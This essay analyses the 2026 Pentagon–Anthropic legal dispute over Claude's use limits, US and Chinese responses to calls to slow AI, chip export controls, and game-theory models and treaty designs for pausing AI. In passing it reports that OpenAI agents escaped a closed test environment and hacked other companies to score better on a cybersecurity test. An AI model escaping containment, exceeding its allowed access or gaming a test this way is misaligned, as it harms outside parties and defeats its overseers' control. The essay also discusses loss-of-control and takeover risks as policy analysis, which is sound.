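Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not contest, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential, an inconsistency that Lin later held against the government.

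Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies that depended on it, like the Pentagon, six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government has since conceded that Hegseth had no authority to order this, according to Mondaq.

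On 3 March Hegseth signed formal determinations against Anthropic under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No agreement followed, and days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

These measures threatened far more of Anthropic's business than the contract. Anthropic, which had an interest in making the harm look large, told the court that they could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 and that more than a hundred worried business customers had contacted it. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown in the spring, but by then Lin had temporarily blocked many of the measures.

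### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress, who answer to voters, should decide how the country fights, rather than a software company. If each supplier could rule out lawful operations, a commander's choices would depend on the opinions of several company boards. Joel Thayer, a lawyer who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses".

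The Pentagon also worried about how Anthropic's limits would work in practice. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception, which seems impractical during a battle. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that Claude had also refused some government requests, including ones about threat assessments and intercepted messages describing violence. At least some refusals had an ordinary explanation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version when Claude turned down its prompts in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

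Anthropic's best argument is about reliability. Amodei wrote to Michael that the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations. He thought Claude could not yet be trusted to choose and attack targets, where a mistake might kill the wrong people. An aircraft maker makes a similar judgement when it refuses to certify a plane for a certain load, and this is not seen as interfering with military command. Anthropic also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

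The reliability argument is weaker for surveillance. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, a concern that would apply even if Claude worked reliably. And it told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A government could answer that elected legislators should close gaps in the law.

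The two sides may not have disagreed much about the uses themselves. In February, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (WFMD, 2026). If so, the limits would have restricted it little in practice. But officials may want to keep an option they don't plan to use, and Anthropic could not be sure that their successors would share that lack of interest.

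### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March because the two determinations rested on different laws. It won the California case on 27 August and lost the Washington case on 25 September.

| | California, Judge Lin | District of Columbia appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
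| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Measures under review | Trump's and Hegseth's announcements and the section 3252 designation | Exclusion of Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
| Court's view of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Refusal of a contract term |
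| Court's view of the procedure | No chance to object beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance to contest |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin called the government's measures "illegal and baseless". Michael wrote in his memorandum, the only analysis behind the section 3252 designation, that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin took this as direct evidence that the government was retaliating against speech protected by the First Amendment. The two limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance. Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not reach or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no contrary evidence. Lin left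 the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote for the majority that Anthropic deliberately "manipulates" how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. They accepted that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law concerns what a supplier does to a product and does not require a bad motive. They concluded that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

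Both rulings can stand because of the difference between "an adversary" and "any person." ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. The judges' accounts of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging the angry public announcements, which gave her more evidence of retaliation. But Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day after the same dispute, and it would be odd if he had meant one to punish speech and the other merely to enforce a contract policy.

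Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington, arguing that the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress meant, PJ Media reports. At the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her objection has some force. Developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading would probably let the Pentagon treat most of its AI suppliers as risks.

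Both disputes may continue. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), Michigan Public expected the government to fight the California ruling.

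### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. Under his January order, any company signing a new AI contract was supposed to accept "any lawful use". OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

It is less clear what OpenAI gave up. In a leaked message, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". He had just lost a customer to OpenAI, so his description is poor evidence of what the contract contains. Some employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

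By the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. A spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which the outlet says happened eight months after the designation. The 180 days had ended at the start of September. The exclusion covers only the Pentagon and its contractors' work for it, so other federal agencies may still use Claude.

### A limit on use, set by a supplier

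The Pentagon wanted Claude enough to use it for about two years and to consider compelling Anthropic to supply it. But it wanted even more to avoid restrictions on how it used the model, so it gave up one of the best available. This does not fit the premise that states use whatever gives them an advantage, although the loss was modest because other companies sold comparable models. The evidence that the Pentagon wanted the two excluded uses is much weaker than the evidence that it wanted Claude, since it denied wanting those uses.

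Anthropic's terms limited two uses of its models and did not restrict how anyone trained new ones. In April 2026, during the lawsuits, the company announced a more capable model, Mythos, and discussed it with the White House. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Mythos around that time. The dispute therefore did not visibly delay frontier AI. It probably inconvenienced the Pentagon for some months while its staff and contractors replaced Claude.

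Neither side could fully check the other. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would have had to take the Pentagon's word that nobody was using Claude for surveillance. The Pentagon could test each new model before installing it, but Rao still called the technology "a fundamental black box". Governments trying to enforce an agreement on AI would face both problems, and they would have less reason to trust each other than a customer and its supplier had.

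This case shows how hard a military may fight a limit on a tool it values, and can fairly be cited to support doubts that governments will slow AI. The Pentagon fought even though it said it had no interest in the two uses Anthropic prohibited. But it was resisting limits set by a private company. By asking for "all lawful uses", it accepted whatever limits the law sets, so a statute against the two uses would have bound it whichever company supplied the AI. The case does not show how hard the Pentagon would have lobbied against such a statute, or whether it would have accepted a treaty that also bound China.

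The dispute is also weak evidence of how the Pentagon would respond to a pause. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. If every company had to stop training larger models, the Pentagon could not buy a newer model from anyone, and it might resist more strongly. On the other hand, it could keep using its existing models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic's terms would not have allowed.

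The dispute also showed that a government can put heavy pressure on a frontier AI company without being a large customer. The contract was worth at most $200 million, but Anthropic estimated the possible damage in the billions, mainly because other businesses feared losing their own government work. Lin struck down the broadest measures, so a government that wanted to slow AI this way would need firmer legal authority than Hegseth had.

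## How Washington and Beijing answered the calls to slow AI in 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over two uses of Claude, people at the leading AI companies asked governments for a way to slow frontier AI. The American and Chinese governments agreed to discuss the risks with each other, but by late November neither had agreed to slow its own companies. Washington was still trying to slow frontier AI in China, as it had since 2022, by restricting the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

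### What the companies and their staff asked for

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other frontier companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means using AI systems to do the research that produces better ones. The signatories wrote that the companies believe they could be close to this, and that it is hard to predict how much it would speed up progress. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

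According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted tools to slow AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The request was modest, since a government could have granted it in full without delaying any model.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with Amodei that the technology was moving too fast, according to Martin in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

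Martin, a former Treasury official, also explains why they spoke of pacing rather than a pause. Many people in the industry believe that someone will eventually invent whatever can be invented, a view close to Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. They therefore see an indefinite halt as impractical, but "just enough drag" might give society time to prepare.

Both appeals came mainly in response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused some of its training in response, and Anthropic later paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Altman then said developers might "have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*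 (2026).

Short pauses like these do a company little harm. A longer one is harder, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Martin adds that both were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Their problem resembles the security dilemma between states, except that American companies have a government that could require all of them to slow down.

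### Washington's answer

In June the US government issued an order on voluntary testing of new models before release. It also reportedly suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Neither step would do much to slow development, because companies can decline the tests and can keep training new models while foreign access is suspended.

President Donald Trump refused to go further on September 24, while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington. He said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes the remark from Bloomberg. He resisted new guardrails to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

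On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new name for AI in general. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. The accord resembles Amodei's first step because outsiders would examine what the companies do. But it is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so an auditor who found a dangerous model could report it but could not use the accord to make the company wait.

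The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*).

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. He gave economic reasons, calling AI the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and talking about prosperity and growth, according to Interfax-Ukraine. But back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super".

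KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details. He was under pressure at the time from technology outages that had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. After the summit, he told Fox News that he would accept "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

Other parts of Trump's press conference pointed towards faster development. He urged communities to accept data centres, although voters of both parties had just shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited construction. He also said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad. That might slow some projects, but it is meant to keep the industry in the United States.

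Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the clearest military reason. On CNBC he blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and argued that the United States could best defend itself by keeping its laboratories "at the frontier". Trump made the strategic argument more briefly, saying "Whoever wins SI wins."

A few members of Congress want much more. After Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published a warning on 22 November about losing control of superintelligence, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wrote a post calling on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, in the older sense of AI far more capable than people. Her proposal is a long way from becoming law. Even two narrower bills from Senator Mark Kelly, which would preserve human judgement in military uses of AI, had not passed five months after he introduced them.

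### Beijing's answer

Chinese officials spoke more favorably of safeguards than Trump did, but they did not offer to slow down either. On the day Trump claimed that China agreed with him, Xi was at the White House urging safeguards to keep AI "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's claim is compatible with Xi's remarks if Trump meant only that neither country wanted to hold the technology back.

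On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked whether talks with Washington would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. He said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel and the system to be "fair and equitable", and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on both countries to develop and govern AI jointly and to discuss global rules. He said AI should promote "common prosperity" and "common security", according to Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

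These are mainly arguments about development and fairness, with security mentioned in general terms. Neither man gave a military reason for continuing, but this is weak evidence about what Chinese leaders want, since governments seldom announce their military plans. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

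China restricts AI at home. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public must control its content, and services able to influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Rules on services that imitate human companions took effect in July 2026. These rules can delay a product and have forced companies to change some products. But the 2023 rules exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so a company can train a larger model while it waits for permission to release the previous one.

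China also has reasons to distrust an American proposal to slow down. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because it expected to fall further behind in an open race. Chinese leaders may expect to catch up, and if so, they would lose more than Japan did from an agreement that locked in the current ranking. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

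Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI. Beijing would have trouble keeping their interest if its companies stopped releasing better models.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that the channel did not continue under the next US president.

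The Trump administration showed little interest in reviving the talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, whose abilities alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two sides quietly discussed an emergency channel, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). After the visit, Bessent said the aim was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported. He later said the talks might also cover agents that nobody can control.

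China's commerce ministry says the first session of the AI dialogue took place during trade talks from 20 to 23 September. The dialogue is part of those talks and is led by the same people, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men can speak for their governments, while the technical experts in Geneva could do so only in part. But a dispute over tariffs or chips could now interrupt talks about safety.

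The channel is meant for emergencies. AI agents from one country might, for example, break into the other's power grid, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that the country responsible would struggle to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction". Its value depends on details the governments had not published when they announced it. Ben Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Bessent did not make clear in his New York speech on 10 November whether the channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic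 stability* (2026).

The table lists the main public statements. China's September terms come from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting comes from Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 September | Summit terms, published separately by each government | Talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next session in November, and a channel for incidents |
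| 10 November | Bessent's speech in New York | Exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, keeping human judgement in command, and direct alerts about serious incidents |
| 19 November | China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | More coordination against safety risks, and AI that always remains under human control |
| 20 November | Trump's press conference | "Joint guardrails", with no details |
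| 20 November | Bessent's interview with CNBC | A person's involvement in major military operations |

None of these statements, as published or reported, commits either country to a slower pace. On 20 November, Bessent and Trump spoke of AI as a race with China. Bessent said, "We must stay ahead," and Trump said the United States was leading, with China second.

Before the September session, the Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had urged both governments to put pacing on the agenda. Others considered that premature. Kyle Chan of Brookings said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and preferred narrow projects such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises.

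Exchanging test methods could still help the two governments agree later on when to stop training a dangerous model, which would be hard if they could not agree on how to recognise one. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Slowing a rival with chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It gave military reasons, including that China could use such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies like advanced chips.

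Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips, running together for weeks or months. A company with fewer or slower chips has to train smaller models, wait longer for results or run fewer experiments. The United States can restrict the supply because few companies can make the chips or the machines used to produce them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

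The United States used this policy to slow a rival's frontier AI, so the claim that governments never slow the technology is false as it stands. But its own armed forces gave up nothing, and the cost fell on Nvidia and other companies that lost sales. Someone who expects military competition to drive AI forward would have predicted a policy like this.

The delay caused by the controls is hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Chinese companies might have trailed by several months even without the controls, so seven months is closer to a maximum than a best guess for the delay. The performance gap that Abiri cites also shrank while the controls were in force.

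Loopholes helped Chinese companies keep up. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, which calculated about as fast as its best chip but fell outside the limit because it exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The Commerce Department closed that loophole in October 2023, but Chinese companies kept the chips they had already bought. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the model it released in December 2024 on about 2,000 H800s. A month later it released another model, which performed nearly as well as one OpenAI had previewed in September. Other Chinese companies smuggled chips in or rented computing power in foreign data centres.

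The controls still hurt Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The chip shortage may also limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve more than it limits the quality of their best models, an effect that comparing the best models would miss. So far, the evidence seems to support a delay of at most a few months in the best models. That delay could grow if American companies keep adding computing power faster than Chinese ones.

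Trump then loosened the controls. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell China the H200 under licence, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. By Nvidia's specifications, an H200 can do nearly seven times as many calculations per second as the H20, the weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China after the 2023 rules. Large sales could have undone much of the controls' effect.

In November 2026 Bessent said China had placed few orders for the H200 while it tried to develop its own chips, an area where he thought it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times. He had a political interest in playing down the sales. If he is right, though, China is accepting some delay to its own AI by forgoing computing power it could have now, so that it will depend less on the United States later.

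On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, restricting the use of advanced chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could again restrict exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would be content to sell none, but acknowledged that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves."

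If China succeeds, the United States will lose its main means of slowing Chinese AI without China's consent. The controls also make that consent harder to get, because a government already trying to hold China back will have trouble persuading it that a joint slowdown is meant for everyone's safety.

### Whether fear of AI leads to haste or restraint

Officials in both countries treated AI as a security matter in 2026. Security fears can lead a government to speed up AI development or to slow it down, and Bessent cited them as a reason to speed up. His claim that American companies protect the country by staying ahead has some merit, because a better model can find weaknesses in a computer network before an attacker does. But AI agents built by a leading American company carried out the July break-in. A lead over China does not protect against such accidents, and rushing to extend it could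 make them more likely.

Fear also brought the two governments together. The Trump administration wanted no AI dialogue until Mythos alarmed it. Both governments face the risk that terrorists will use AI to make a biological weapon, or that AI agents will escape their owners' control, and neither can remove these risks just by beating the other. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, which fits Jervis's account of states that feel safe.

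So far, fear of AI has led only to measures that slow neither side's progress, such as a hotline and an exchange of test methods. Trump wanted no change in September and promised joint guardrails in November, but in the same November press conference he described AI as a winner-takes-all race. It is too early to treat his promise as a change of policy. A serious accident might lead to one. Liao expects mistakes with military AI to keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider".

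The military argument also omits the economic reasons for much of the resistance to slowing AI. Trump's condition for accepting regulation concerned the trillions of dollars at stake. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach as much as 2.5% of American output in 2027, and AI shares fell after Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace. An American president would still have this economic objection even if Beijing made a perfectly reliable promise to slow down.

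## Proposed agreements to pause AI, and whether they could be checked

By late November 2026, neither the United States nor China had offered to slow its own AI companies, but researchers had designed agreements under which both countries would pause AI development. Each government would have to find such an agreement worth signing and then worth complying with. A simple game-theory model shows when that is likely.

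### A game with two states

In an illustrative game with invented numbers, two equally strong states each decide whether to pause frontier AI or race. If both pause, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, neither gains a lead and each gets 3.

Racing might also end in a catastrophe that harms both states, such as losing control of a superintelligence. The expected loss, which is the probability of the catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would do, is *C* when one state races and *D* when both do. State A's payoff comes first in each cell.

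| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 4, 4 | −*C*, 10 − *C* |
| **A races** | 10 − *C*, −*C* | 3 − *D*, 3 − *D* |

If *C* and *D* are both 0, racing is best whatever the rival does, because 10 beats 4 and 3 beats 0. Both states therefore race and get 3, although each would have got 4 if neither had raced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Racing against a paused rival yields 10 − *C*, which is less than the 4 from a mutual pause once *C* exceeds 6. A mutual pause is then stable, meaning that neither state gains by breaking it alone. But mutual racing can be stable too, because a state that stops alone gets −*C* instead of 3 − *D*, which is better only if *D* exceeds *C* by more than 3.

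| *C* | *D* | Both pause | Racing alone | Pausing alone | Both race | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 3 | Both race |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | −7 | −4 | Both pause, or both race |
| 7 | 12 | 4 | 3 | −7 | −9 | Both pause |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | −2 | −5 | One races and the other pauses |

Verification matters most when *C* and *D* are both 7. Each state then wants to do whatever the other does, so it has to guess what its rival will choose. A state does better by pausing only if it is more than 75% sure that its rival will pause. Inspectors who raised that confidence from 50% to 80% would lead both states to pause instead of race, without changing what either government wants. If *C* and *D* were both 12, a state would need only one-third confidence that its rival will pause.

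When *C* and *D* are 0, a state is tempted to race even if it knows its rival has paused. Inspections help only if they catch cheating early enough for the other side to restart, which cuts the cheater's payoff from 10 to 3. To deter cheating, they would need at least a six in seven chance of catching it in time. When *C* is 7 and *D* is 12, each state would rather pause even if its rival races, so inspections matter little.

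*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, reaches similar results with a fuller model. The model lets the two states differ in strength, and it varies how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build one. The paper finds four "strategic worlds". In "Preemption" both states race, in "Trust" either a race or a pause is stable, and in "Safe Harmony" both pause. In "Subversion" the leader pauses out of fear while the weaker state races to overtake it.

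In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause is hardest when the two states are nearly level, because cutting corners might then decide who wins. It becomes easier if winning brings less of an advantage or if neither state is sure that a sprint would succeed. The narrow gap between American and Chinese AI models therefore makes a pause harder, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for one currently looks limited.

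### Whether leaders believe in the loss

These results depend on what leaders believe *C* and *D* to be. Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of AI researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the illustrative game, a leader who believed that estimate would prefer a mutual pause to racing alone only if the harm were above 40, or ten times the value of the pause. For a leader who put the risk at 1%, the harm would have to be above 600.

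Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of AI is rising, and cite a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But leaders, rather than voters or researchers, decide whether to sign a treaty, and even a leader who believes in the danger might think it comes mainly from the rival's carelessness. Racing alone would then look fairly safe, as it did to the West Point cadets.

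*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the military case for racing to build superintelligence also gives states reasons not to race. That case assumes that superintelligence could overpower a great power's armed forces, including its nuclear deterrent. Leaders who believe this should also expect a rival to consider attacking the project before it succeeds, and should fear losing control of such a powerful system. A democracy should also worry about whoever at home controls it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to, which corresponds to the "Trust" world.

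Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states deter rivals from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. The leading state could instead promise never to use its AI to threaten others' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that rivals might doubt this promise because an overwhelmingly powerful state might lose little by breaking it compared with what it could gain, and because the officials who made it may be replaced. Rivals would find it easier to believe in a halt to AI development that inspectors could check.

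The argument in *The Manhattan Trap* applies only to leaders who expect a decisive military advantage, not to those who want economic growth or a general lead in technology. Katzke and Futerman also think a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would help inspectors. That is doubtful while the companies training the largest models also sell them for civilian use.

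### A draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, thinks companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe before they build it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in as many other countries as possible.

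The treaty would limit how much computation a training run could use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the treaty would ban another run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

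To enforce this, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and put large groups of them in monitored data centres. Nobody could keep a cluster outside those centres that was more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common format for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP.

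The treaty would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating easier to hide. Limits on chips would be much less useful if people were still free to find ways to train the same model with fewer chips. Officials would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers.

Each government would want assurance that no other had a secret project, and a military exemption would remove that assurance. A military data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days. Without an exemption, armies could still run existing large models and train small ones for drones.

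A country that cheated or stayed outside the agreement could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt its AI project. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information and lacks political support today. They consider a pause by the United States alone close to useless, because a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

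### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published another design in July 2026. Its six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The design is a detailed story of what governments should do. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement of the plan, describes how American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

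*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarizes a plan in which the two countries agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve until it matches top human experts in 2035, then pause for five years. This is slower than the alternative, but still fast. By the mid-2030s, just 8% of Americans would be in paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

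Each country would declare its computing power. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, describes a halt to all training while governments negotiate. "Total Research Transparency" would follow, requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

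These rules don't allow classified military training runs, which would count as covert projects. The scenario includes a covert project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of around 200 million worldwide. The plan's authors estimate a less than 10% chance that such a project would stay hidden and advance fast enough to win. But *Additional research for Plan A* says they had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. One reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that China might sign and cheat, because the agreement would slow the United States even if the secret project failed.

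The response to cheating includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries deliberately leave their data centres vulnerable to one another. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* objects that this could lead a country to strike first, or to strike by mistake during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack, whereas these data centres would be easy to destroy and extremely valuable. The objection is strong, and it also applies to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

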